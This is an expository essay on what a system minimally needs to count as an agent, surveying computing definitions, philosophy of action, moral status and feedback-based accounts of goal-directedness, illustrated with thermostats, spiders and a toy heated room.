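# Minimal Machine Agency: What a System Must Have to Count as an Agent

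## What the question asks, and the systems used to test an answer

An agent, in the most general sense, is something that acts. People are the standard example, and most writers add animals. In everyday speech, people also say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 °C or that a chess program is trying to win the queen, just as they say that a friend is trying to catch a train. Few people would seriously say that a falling rock is trying to reach the ground, although it does so at least as reliably as the thermostat gets the room to 20 °C. What, if anything, do the thermostat, the program and the friend have in common that the rock lacks?

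The laws of physics do not readily show what makes something an agent. The doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) points out that the same laws hold in a volume of space whether or not it contains a human. A volume with a human in it is still different, and usually more dangerous, but it is hard to state what the difference is. Being distinct and cohesive is not enough to make something an agent, because a soap bubble is both.

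Philosophers have used the word "agency" both more widely and more narrowly than this puzzle needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very wide sense in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. Agency is then nearly everywhere, since even a rock acts on the ground it hits. In the narrower and more usual sense, agency is the capacity for intentional action, which the standard theory explains by the agent's mental states. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because they care about their own motives, as a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. A person who reflects in this way has full agency. Minimal agency is the least a system must have to count as an agent at all, so it must require more than causal interaction but less than reflection on one's own motives.

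"Agent" can also mean someone who acts for somebody else, such as an estate agent. Much early writing on computer agents used the word this way, but we can set that sense aside, because anyone who acts on another's behalf must first be able to act.

### Conditions, and some terms from machine learning

To ask what a system "must have" is to ask for conditions, which can be necessary, sufficient, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives everyday examples. Using the key is necessary for opening a locked front door without violence. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, if all elephants have them, but it is not necessary, since other animals might have trunks too. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is, by the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

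Most accounts of agency list several conditions and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient, so one counterexample is enough to refute them. For example, a clear agent that never learns would refute an account that requires learning, and a clear non-agent that senses and responds would refute an account that treats sensing and responding as sufficient.

A policy is the rule that determines what a system does, or the probability of each possible action, given what it has observed. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its whole policy is to suck if its current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

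A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how well it serves a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way with probability 0.25. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has 0.30, so the policy "go right" serves the goal better.

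A machine's designer usually chooses the numbers, and may choose them badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a designer who scores the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it collects. The vacuum cleaner would then score highest by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back on it, and cleaning it again.

Designers can train a policy instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that lead to more reward over time. For example, a program plays a video game thousands of times and gradually makes more of the moves that raise its score. In supervised learning, the procedure adjusts the system to reproduce given correct outputs for given inputs, such as the label "cat" for photographs that people have labelled that way. A frozen policy is one that does not change after training.

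### The early computing definitions

In the 1990s "agent" became a fashionable word in computing, and definitions multiplied. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten of them and noted that the FAQ for an internet mailing list on software agents gave no authoritative definition.

The best-known definition, Russell and Norvig's, counts as an agent anything we can view as using sensors to perceive its environment and effectors (later "actuators") to act on it. It is short and covers people, robots and programs. It also covers a pocket calculator, with the keys as sensors and the display as an actuator. The calculator perceives the sequence "2 + 2 =" and, with arithmetic as its policy, acts by displaying "4". Nothing in the definition rules out any of these steps. Franklin and Graesser showed that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever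 supplies input and takes output, and if taking input is sensing and giving output is acting.

Russell and Norvig raised the calculator example themselves and did not see it as a problem. They meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to sort everything into agents and non-agents. On this view, we may treat a calculator as an agent, but doing so adds nothing to our understanding of calculators. That is a fair reply from engineers, who aim to design things. It does not help someone who wants to know whether the calculator is an agent, because it replaces that question with one about which descriptions are useful.

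Other definitions required more than input and output but still admitted trivial cases. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, considered autonomous rational action, where "autonomous" means working without direct human guidance and "rational" means maximising some measure of performance. A transistor, which is little more than an electronic switch, meets this definition. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, defined an agent as an entity whose state somebody views as made up of mental components such as beliefs and commitments. He noted that a light switch qualifies, because one can coherently treat it as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that people want current, but that this description gains nothing, since everyone already has a simpler, mechanical one. So mental vocabulary does not exclude trivial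 cases by itself, at least when anyone may apply it to anything.

Pattie Maes, an agent researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined an agent in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994) as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex, changing environment. The goals can be end states to reach, rewards to maximise, or internal needs to keep within bounds. A year later, in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, Maes wrote instead of computational systems that sense and act autonomously and so realise the goals or tasks "for which they are designed". A system that "tries" to fulfill goals has those goals itself, whereas the goals a system is "designed" for are its engineer's. Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether the later definition excluded a payroll program, which also has a task it was designed for.

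Franklin and Graesser instead defined an autonomous agent as a system that sits within an environment and is part of it. The system senses and acts on that environment over time to further "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. The payroll program no longer qualifies, because its output does not normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until it is called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, although one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might pass. The simplest agents under this definition include thermostats and bacteria. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, writing that strange things happen at the extremes, but conceded that the class was too large to be of much use without further conditions.

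The weak spot is the phrase "its own agenda". Franklin and Graesser allowed the agenda to be either evolved drives, as in animals, or goals that another agent designed in. If designed-in goals count as the system's own, it is unclear what "own" excludes, but if they don't, most of the software that Franklin and Graesser wanted to call agents fails to qualify.

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) generalized from difficulties like this one. They argued that most of the definitions are incomplete because they rely on intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal, and that nobody can use these definitions to find out whether a given system is an agent without first settling what those words mean. "Action" causes the most trouble. If an action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it, then defining an agent as a thing that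 acts is circular.

Ordinary usage does not supply a ready account of action either. Wooldridge and Jennings borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and started the First World War, and each of these seems a valid description of the same event. Tracing causes backwards does not settle where an action begins. A person waves because an arm lifts, the arm lifts because muscles contract, the muscles contract because neurons fire, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

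The complaint seems right, and it shows that the early definitions fail in two ways. If "perceive" and "act" mean only taking input and producing output, they are clear, but the calculator counts as an agent. The definitions exclude the calculator if the words have the full sense they have for people, but that sense already contains the idea that needed defining. Barandiaran and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building up from the organisation of living cells. They require a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. Other writers have used feedback, prediction, or cause and effect instead.

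### The test cases

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its maker happened to have in mind, and they admitted this of their own. One of the definitions they collected demands action in the real world, which suits robots and excludes all software. Another demands dialogue and negotiation, which suits assistants on a network and would exclude most robots. One remedy is to fix the examples beforehand and put every proposal to the same list:

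- A rock, which falls when somebody drops it and otherwise stays where it is.
- A pocket calculator, which displays "4" after somebody presses "2 + 2 =".
- A thermostat, which switches a heater on when the room is colder than its set point (the value it works to maintain, say 20 °C) and off when the room is warmer.
- A chess program, which searches through possible continuations of the game and plays the move that scores best.
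- AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability.
- An image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat".
- A reinforcement learner in training, such as a program that is still getting better at a video game.
- Its frozen policy, the same program after training has stopped.
- A bacterium, which swims towards food and away from poison while its metabolism keeps rebuilding its body.
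- A language model, which takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word.
- A software agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools and memory to carry out tasks, such as finding and mending a fault in a company's code.

In the 1990s, "software agent" meant any agent that operated inside a computer system, such as Sumpy, a program that Franklin and others built to move through a file system, compressing and backing up files. Today the term mostly refers to programs built around language models.

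The most useful systems to compare are those that closely resemble each other, because anyone who calls one an agent but not the other has to identify the difference that matters. AlphaGo's policy network and an image classifier both take in a grid of numbers and output a probability for each option. DeepMind even began training the policy network with supervised learning, on the moves of strong human players. But a move changes the board once AlphaGo plays it, whereas a label doesn't change the photograph. The reinforcement learner and its frozen policy may play an identical game today, but only the learner will play differently next week because of it. A language model and a software agent can contain the same network.

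### What a good criterion must do

A definition of agency must exclude rocks. This is harder than it sounds because a rock can produce a good outcome by accident. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If outcomes are scored by how little water gets through, the rock gets the best possible score. So producing a good outcome, or even the best possible one, is not enough for agency.

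A definition must also avoid the circularity that Barandiaran and colleagues found. It must either leave out words like "perceive", "act" and "goal" or define them without mentioning agents. This makes it harder to meet another of their requirements, that the definition capture what scientists and ordinary speakers already mean by "agent". Everyday concepts are imprecise, and strict definitions easily come out too narrow or too broad. A precise definition will probably have to revise some ordinary judgements.

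A minimal criterion must not require rich mental states, meaning beliefs, desires, intentions and conscious experience as philosophers ascribe them to people, because it is disputed whether machines have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it far from obvious whether artificial systems have any such states, on the view that the states must really exist inside the system. If a criterion required them, most of the systems on the list would stay undecided until the dispute ended. A system that does have rich mental states can still meet a minimal criterion.

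Lastly, an answer must give a verdict on every case, with a reason. The verdict can be unpopular, such as that a thermostat is an agent, provided that the reason is clear and applies in the same way to the calculator and the bacterium. The verdict may also need to specify the system's surroundings, because on Franklin and Graesser's account, a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a room without light.

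## Whether an agent needs beliefs, desires or consciousness

Philosophers who deny that a thermostat is an agent usually argue from an account of human action. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is something that can act intentionally.
2. To act intentionally is to act for reasons, and the agent's beliefs and desires cause or explain any action done for reasons.
3. Thermostats, chess programs and other simple machines have no beliefs or desires.
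4. So these machines are not agents.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It would put the thermostat, the calculator and the chess program in the same class as the rock.

### Where the premises come from

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. If someone who knocked a cup off the table explains that she was startled, she tells us why the cup fell but gives no reason for knocking it. Anscombe saw that this sense of "Why?" is hard to define without circular use of "reason for acting" and "action". Barandiaran and colleagues found much the same difficulty in the computing definitions. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, because it starts from a question people ask each other rather than from events inside the agent.

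The first premise is compatible with the fact that people do many things unintentionally. Suppose you turn on a light, which alerts a burglar you did not know was there. Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event under two descriptions. You did it intentionally under the description "turning on the light", and that is enough to make alerting the burglar something you did. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, unintentional actions count as actions because of their tie to intentional action.

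The requirement for beliefs and desires comes from Davidson, who argued in 1963 that the reasons that explain an action are also its causes. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, illustrates this kind of theory with an arm going up in a seminar. The movement is an action if it is caused by the person's desire to ask a question and their belief that a raised arm signals this. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the arm go up, the person has not raised it. Anscombe did not accept that reasons are causes, which is why the second premise has to read "cause or explain". Their disagreement makes little difference for the thermostat, which cannot answer the question "Why?" and, if the third premise is true, does not have the beliefs and desires that Davidson required.

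Davidson also saw that a movement can be caused by the right mental states without being an action. He imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope, to be rid of the weight and danger of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His intention caused the movement he intended, but loosening his grip was not something he did. Defenders of the standard theory therefore add that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes specifying that way as the theory's most serious and persistent problem. The climber seems to lack control over his hands, and it is not obvious that control requires beliefs and desires.

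### The spider's legs

Harry Frankfurt made this case in 1978 with the example of a spider. When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its legs. If a child ties strings to the legs and pulls them through exactly the same motions, the child moves them. Frankfurt held that this difference is the same as the one between a person raising an arm and somebody else lifting it. *Mind and Reality*, a set of lecture notes, argues that intention cannot make the difference in the spider's case, because spiders do not have intentions. If the difference is the same in people, then intention does not make it in people either.

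A minimal criterion needs only the first half of this, that spiders act without intentions. The second half is more ambitious, and a defender of the standard theory can resist it by saying that human action differs in kind from spider action. One could also reply that spiders do have intentions. This has some plausibility, because *Portia*, a jumping spider, will climb down from its perch and take a detour to come up behind dangerous prey. But it would be strange if we had to wait for such findings before deciding whether a spider moved its own legs. Steward points out that we seem to know it did, whether or not it has anything worth calling a belief or an intention.

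Steward adds human cases, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch or fiddling with a piece of jewellery. Others cite driving and jazz improvisation, where people respond skilfully without deliberating. Defenders of the standard theory answer that such behaviour usually serves a longer-term intention, which need not be conscious at the time. This answer works well for driving, since the driver intends to get home, but less well for scratching an itch, and there is no sign that a walking spider has a longer-term intention.

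It is less clear what would replace intention. Frankfurt proposed guidance, meaning that an agent guides its movement while the movement is happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of the standard theory have since argued that the theory can explain guidance too. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews later theories built on Frankfurt's view, finds problems in the existing versions, and recommends a return to Anscombe.

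In 2009 Tyler Burge extended agency to certain single-celled organisms. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes his account of primitive agency as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behaviour must come from the individual's central capacities and not purely from its sub-systems. Burge took this idea from animals with nervous systems, where physiologists distinguish actions under central control from reflexes such as the knee jerk, and applied something like it to single cells. Primitive actions in this sense do not necessarily require reason or a mind.

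Steward doubts that agency extends to creatures as simple as the single-celled paramecium. The direction in which a paramecium swims depends on fairly few factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If these factors fix its movements completely, Steward suggests, nothing is left for the paramecium to settle, and it belongs with robots and self-driving cars. Being easy to predict seems a poor reason to deny agency, since a driver who stops at every red light still stops the car. Steward's argument depends more on a further claim, that an exercise of agency never has to happen exactly when and how it does. This claim would exclude every deterministic program, however sophisticated. It also requires an account of how an animal can settle something that is neither determined nor a matter of chance, and Steward grants that this needs much more explanation.

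The spider is good evidence that an agent need not have intentions. But even if Frankfurt and Burge are right, their examples do not show which machines, if any, are agents. Wong separates whether a particular stretch of behaviour is an action from whether the system can act at all. Frankfurt's contrast answers only the first question, for a creature that most people already accept as an agent. Machines easily show a similar contrast. Wong's example is an output that a system produces through learning, as opposed to one caused by a glitch in the circuit, and he notes that being able to tell these apart does not show that the system is active in any substantial way. The same holds for a calculator, which may display "4" because someone pressed "2 + 2 =" or because of a short circuit.

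### Reasons without beliefs

The second premise might also be too strong. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez, hold that reasons are facts, not mental states. On this view, my reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, not that I believe it is. If so, perhaps a system can act for a reason when its construction or training makes it respond to the facts that favour an action, even if it has no beliefs about those facts. Patrick Butlin has made a similar argument about some reinforcement learners.

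According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard theorists answer that their theory never required reasons to be mental states. Reasons can be the things that beliefs are about. The rain is my reason for taking an umbrella, but I take it only because I believe that it is raining. Mistakes support this answer. If I mishear the forecast and take my umbrella on a dry day, my belief can explain what I did, but no fact about rain can. Similarly, if a thermostat's faulty sensor reads 15 °C in a room at 22 °C, the heater comes on because of the reading, not the room's temperature. Some internal state of the thermostat plays part of the role that beliefs play in people, even if "belief" is too strong a word for it.

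The proposal also counts very simple systems as acting for reasons. Given a thermostat's set point, the fact that the room is cold favours turning on the heater, and the thermostat is designed to respond to that fact. If nothing more is necessary, thermostats act for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, raises a related worry about people. The brain calculates the outcomes of possible movements using motor representations that nobody can reflect on or consciously experience. If acting for reasons required only such calculations, these processes might count as intentional action. Dung therefore requires that the reasons be reasons for the system itself, and in his account this condition reintroduces belief.

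### How thin a belief can be

Whether machines lack beliefs depends on how much a belief involves. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. One reason for such a strict requirement is that it is hard to say what an animal believes. In an example Steward takes from Stephen Stich, a dog barks up a tree at a cat, but it isn't clear that the dog distinguishes cats from squirrels or trees from bushes. Desires raise a similar problem. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour just as well as a desire does.

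Daniel Dennett takes the view at the other extreme, that a system has beliefs if treating it as though it had them yields good predictions. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the narrow, Davidsonian notion of agency requires more. On Longin's reading of Davidson, an agent's mental states must be about the world in their own right, whereas a map represents a city only because people made it to do so. Longin argues that the representations in AI systems similarly come from their developers. This is a serious objection for a top-down program in which an engineer assigns every symbol its meaning. It is harder to apply to a system that learns its internal states from data, although Longin extends it to those systems too.

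Dung takes an intermediate position and borrows a definition of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On this definition, a system with beliefs has informational states that are separate enough from its motivations that it can combine them with other information and use them for different goals. These states have some internal structure, typically with elements that stand for objects or properties. The system must also be sensitive to new information, sort it into categories and revise its states in response to evidence. A thermostat doesn't meet the first condition, because it uses its temperature reading only to switch a heater. A chess program meets more of the definition, since it keeps a structured record of which pieces are on which squares and updates it after every move, but it uses that record for only one goal. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future reinforcement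 learners meet the whole definition.

So the third premise is probably false of some machines if beliefs require as little as Dennett allows, and may be false of a few on Dung's definition. This does not refute the argument as a Davidsonian means it, because the beliefs in the second premise make sense of an action from the agent's own point of view, and the agent reasons from them when deciding what to do. Dung does not treat beliefs as sufficient for intentional agency. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

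### The reply that this changes the subject

A defender of the standard theory can accept nearly everything said about spiders and cells without giving up the theory, because it was meant to explain intentional action. A spider that does not act intentionally is therefore not a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this less demanding reading, on which the standard theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds.

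The phrase "intentional action" may not refer to a single thing. The lecture notes *questions about intentional action* (2009) list five things that philosophers have wanted a theory of it to explain. Spiders act intentionally if the theory is meant to explain movement that the agent guides, but not if it is meant to explain what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately.

The reply is fair, but it also weakens the argument, which seems strong as long as "agent" shifts between two meanings. If "agent" means "intentional agent", the first premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that simple machines are not intentional agents, which few defenders of minimal agency have disputed. If "agent" covers everything that acts, the conclusion is the intended one, but the spider counts against the first premise.

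Part of the dispute is substantive. A sceptic can say that "agent" in the wider sense is only a manner of speaking, as when people say that a volcano destroyed a village or a detergent cleans stains (both examples are Wong's). Defenders of minimal agency have to show that the term marks a real difference between the spider and the detergent.

### Consciousness

Some philosophers argue that an agent must be conscious. This claim appears most often in debates about whether machines can be moral agents. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) collects several versions, including Himma's (2009) view that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If deliberation is part of acting, Himma's view would imply that only conscious things can act.

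Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler distinguishes it from access consciousness, in which information is available for use in memory and reasoning. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that action requires feeling. People drive without being aware of every press of the brake. Someone may believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Semler also notes that the leading theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience.

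The examples are weaker than the point about theories. The driver, the traveller and the teacher are all conscious, so their cases show only that a particular action or belief can lack feeling. They do not show that a being with no feelings at all could act or believe. Someone could accept every example and still hold that unconscious beliefs count as beliefs only in a creature that also has conscious ones. The point about theories does count against that position, because anyone who holds it would have to explain what experience adds to the representations, behaviour and causal roles that the theories already include.

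Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency for two reasons. Consciousness is notoriously hard to understand and investigate, so including it would make agency just as contestable. A concept of agency independent of consciousness can also describe differences between animals and AI systems that debates about consciousness miss. These reasons show why the definition is useful, but they don't prove that an unconscious agent is possible. Dung accepts that some forms of agency might turn out to require experience, but he says this would be a discovery about the world rather than a consequence of what "agency" means.

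### Moral agency and moral status

Some of the resistance to calling a thermostat an agent may come from the word's association with blame and rights. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, meaning roughly that it can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers are agents but not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Moral status is a separate property, which something has if it, or its interests, matter morally to some degree for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but no moral responsibility, and a minimal agent might have neither.

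In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) examined proposals for settling a robot's moral status without first settling whether it has a mind. He calls these proposals "minimalist", a label unrelated to minimal agency. One of them is John Danaher's ethical behaviourism. Danaher argues that if a robot behaves roughly as a being with significant moral status does, we should grant the robot the same status, whatever is going on inside it.

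Köhler tests this on a Blockhead twin, a creature that behaves just like a particular person by looking up every response on a chip. Such a chip is possible in principle because there are only finitely many distinguishable inputs and outputs at any point in a person's life, so somebody could list them all. Suppose a boulder were about to crush either the person or the twin. In Köhler's view, it is very clear that you should save the person, and the best explanation is that the twin has no mind.

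Danaher can answer this because he counts the brain's functional operations as behaviour, and the chip has nothing equivalent to them. But his criterion then picks out exactly the beings that have minds according to functionalism, the theory that defines mental states by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and each other. Köhler argues that this is no coincidence. He imagines every adult on Earth acting as one neuron by phoning other people according to a list of instructions, while the whole network controls a robot body. People who think this system has no mind will readily shut it down to save a human life. If functionalists persuade them that it has a mind like ours, they will face a dilemma. In each case, the judgement about moral status follows the judgement about the mind.

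The argument rests on intuitions about very strange cases, and Köhler limits it to proposals that don't radically revise which things have moral status. Within those limits it is persuasive, and it applies to minimal agency too. If a criterion is designed to avoid the question of minds, meeting it cannot show that a machine matters for its own sake, so we could count the thermostat as an agent and still see nothing wrong with throwing it away.

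### Which agents need rich mental states

Whether an agent needs beliefs, desires or consciousness depends on the kind of agent. Intentional agents in Davidson's sense need beliefs and desires by definition, and Frankfurt's persons also need desires about their desires. Moral agents plausibly need beliefs, since it is hard to see how something could have obligations without any, but whether they must also be conscious is still disputed. Nobody has shown that the kind of agency a spider has requires intentions or full-blown beliefs. Steward suspects that even a spider needs some simpler mental capacities, such as seeing things, wanting them and trying to get them. If "wanting" and "trying" can be explained by what a system does, without mentioning a mind, then some machines may qualify too. A thermostat is the obvious first case to consider because, unlike a detergent, it makes corrections,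 for example when a room gets too cold.

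## Goal-directedness as correction by feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that what gives a machine a purpose is that it corrects its own errors, as a thermostat or a guided torpedo does. The three wanted to make purpose acceptable to science again. Teleology, explanation by ends or goals, had a bad name because it seemed to need causes that come later than their effects, but they thought it did not. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, was meant to forecast from an aircraft's track where it would be when a shell arrived. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

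Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at an object's input and output, not at what is inside it. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event.

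They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, but used examples to show that the distinction is still useful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any particular final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo itself works. This may answer Franklin and Graesser's difficulty with the phrase "its own agenda", since somebody designed both the clock and the torpedo, but only the torpedo steers by a goal.

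The theory is most precise about how a system steers toward a goal. Engineers use "feedback" whenever some of a machine's output returns as input. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the original one, as it can in an amplifier, and corrects nothing. In negative feedback, the returning signal opposes departures from the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, so that how the object acts depends on the difference between its present state and the goal state.

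### A thermostat and a timer

A thermostat senses the temperature, compares the reading with its set point, and switches the heater on if the reading is too low and off if it isn't. The heater changes the temperature of the room, which the thermostat then senses again, completing a feedback loop. The human body regulates its temperature in a similar way. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) takes an example from Wiener in which a fever triggers sweating and widens the blood vessels near the skin, both of which get rid of heat.

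A toy room shows what the loop contributes. Suppose that the room's temperature T changes each minute by

0.02 × (outside temperature − T), plus 0.6 °C if the heater is on.

The first term is heat leaking through the walls, which speeds up as the temperature difference between inside and outside grows. One room has a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever T is below 20 °C. An identical room has a timer that turns the heater on every other minute, whatever the temperature.

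With 5 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 °C a minute. The heater adds 0.6 °C a minute, so it has to run half the time, which is what the timer makes it do. If both rooms start at 20 °C with the heater off, the thermostat also switches the heater on every second minute, and both rooms stay between 19.7 and 20.2 °C. Nobody could tell which room has the thermostat from the temperatures or from when the heaters run.

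If the outside temperature then falls to −5 °C, a room at 20 °C loses 0.5 °C a minute, while the timer still supplies only 0.3 °C on average. The timer's room cools to about 13 °C in an hour and 11 °C in two, and it levels off around 10 °C, where the loss falls to 0.3 °C a minute. The thermostat runs its heater for about five minutes in every six, which keeps its room between 19.5 and 20.1 °C.

The two devices differ in persistence. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome, over a range of disturbances, if the outcome still comes about, or soon returns, when any of those disturbances occurs. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea take a similar notion from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and pair it with plasticity, the tendency to reach the same outcome from different starting points.

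The range matters because no system is persistent against every disturbance. When it is colder than −10 °C outside, the thermostat's heater cannot keep the room at 20 °C even if it runs constantly, and when it is warmer than 20 °C outside, the thermostat cannot cool the room. Persistence also does not depend on where the goal came from. The householder chose 20 °C, whereas some accounts of agency require a system to generate its own norms.

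Feedback doesn't guarantee persistence either. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light. If it turns too sharply and overshoots, the light gives it an even stronger signal to turn back. It then overshoots further the other way, and its swings widen until it misses the light. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

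### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if somebody pushes it up the side. It seems to have both persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Beni and Friston trace to Nagel the general point that an account based on these properties would have to count every process that restores an equilibrium as goal-directed.

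The toy room makes the problem worse, because the timer's room behaves like the ball. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and both rooms are cooled to 15 °C by opening a window, which is then shut. The thermostat brings its room back to 20 °C in about a quarter of an hour. The timer's room also recovers, but takes about 80 minutes to get within a degree. Even the leak term alone has the form of a correction. In a shed with no heater, the temperature changes in proportion to its distance from the outside temperature, as if the shed had the goal of matching it.

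Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball and the shed as passive, since neither supplies its own energy. But this condition gives odd results. They classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that stays outside it, although a soaring bird steers as carefully as a torpedo. A wall thermostat also only controls energy that a boiler supplies, so it counts as active only if we treat the thermostat and the boiler as one object.

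A better test is to change the conditions. If the bowl is tilted, the ball settles in a new place, and if the weather changes, the room with the timer settles at a new temperature. Both settle wherever the forces balance, and nothing compensates when that balance shifts. The thermostat compensates for colder weather by running the heater longer. This difference is real but one of degree, since the thermostat cannot fully compensate below −10 °C.

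Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of possible states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set (the target), despite disturbances. The definition allows for degrees. The ball and its valley meet it, as do a growing tree and a team of people building a house, who will replace a wall if somebody removes it overnight. A satellite does not, because a push leaves it in a different orbit with no tendency to return. A bottle cap does not either, because it keeps water in but does not bring back water that has escaped.

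Optimising systems differ in robustness, meaning the variety and size of the disturbances they can absorb. A barrier halfway down a valley stops a ball from rolling to the bottom. A robot built to get the ball there can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and valley with the robot form a more robust system than the ball and valley alone.

The two systems also differ in retargetability, Flint's term for whether a tiny change could give a system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas changing where the ball rolls to rest means digging a new valley. Flint cautiously suggests that changes of this kind may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

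Robustness and retargetability together are a better test of goal-directedness than either is alone. The timer is easy to retarget, since running the heater for 40% of the time instead of 50% lowers the room's resting temperature from 20 to 17 °C, but the next change in the weather shifts that temperature again. The ball can be fairly robust but is hard to retarget. Turning the thermostat's dial sets a new temperature, which the thermostat holds as firmly as the old one. Retargetability, like robustness, comes in degrees, however, because mounting the bowl on a pivot would let a fingertip move the ball's resting place.

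Flint's definition is hard to use for deciding what counts as an agent, because it applies to whole systems. The thermostat and its room together are an optimising system, but for Flint, the question of whether the thermostat is "the optimiser" need not have an answer. We can separate the part that acts from the part it acts on in the robot's case, but not in a tree. In a review published beneath the essay, the reviewer also objects that optimisation alone is too broad a criterion, since it includes bacteria that spread an infection and runaway global warming. The reviewer proposes adding learning, so that an agent can steer towards its goal without knowing beforehand what kind of world it is in.

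### Goals outside, control inside

Babcock and McShea go further than Flint, holding that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. They separate goal-directedness from agency. In their "field theory", a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. Gravity guides the rock. A dung beetle steers by polarised light in the sky as it rolls its ball away from a dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Their nerves and muscles were intact, but they had no internal source of information about which way to go.

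Agency, on this theory, depends on how much of the control is internal. A swimmer who heads out to sea to get away from noisy children is acting as an agent because her own wants direct her muscles, while a swimmer dragged out by a current is not, even though she is also moving in a definite direction. Control is internal when larger structures inside the system direct smaller ones, and the more such layers a system has, the more agency it can have. The rock has almost no agency, the bacterium has a little and the beetle has more. Babcock and McShea also find some agency in a hurricane, whose rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

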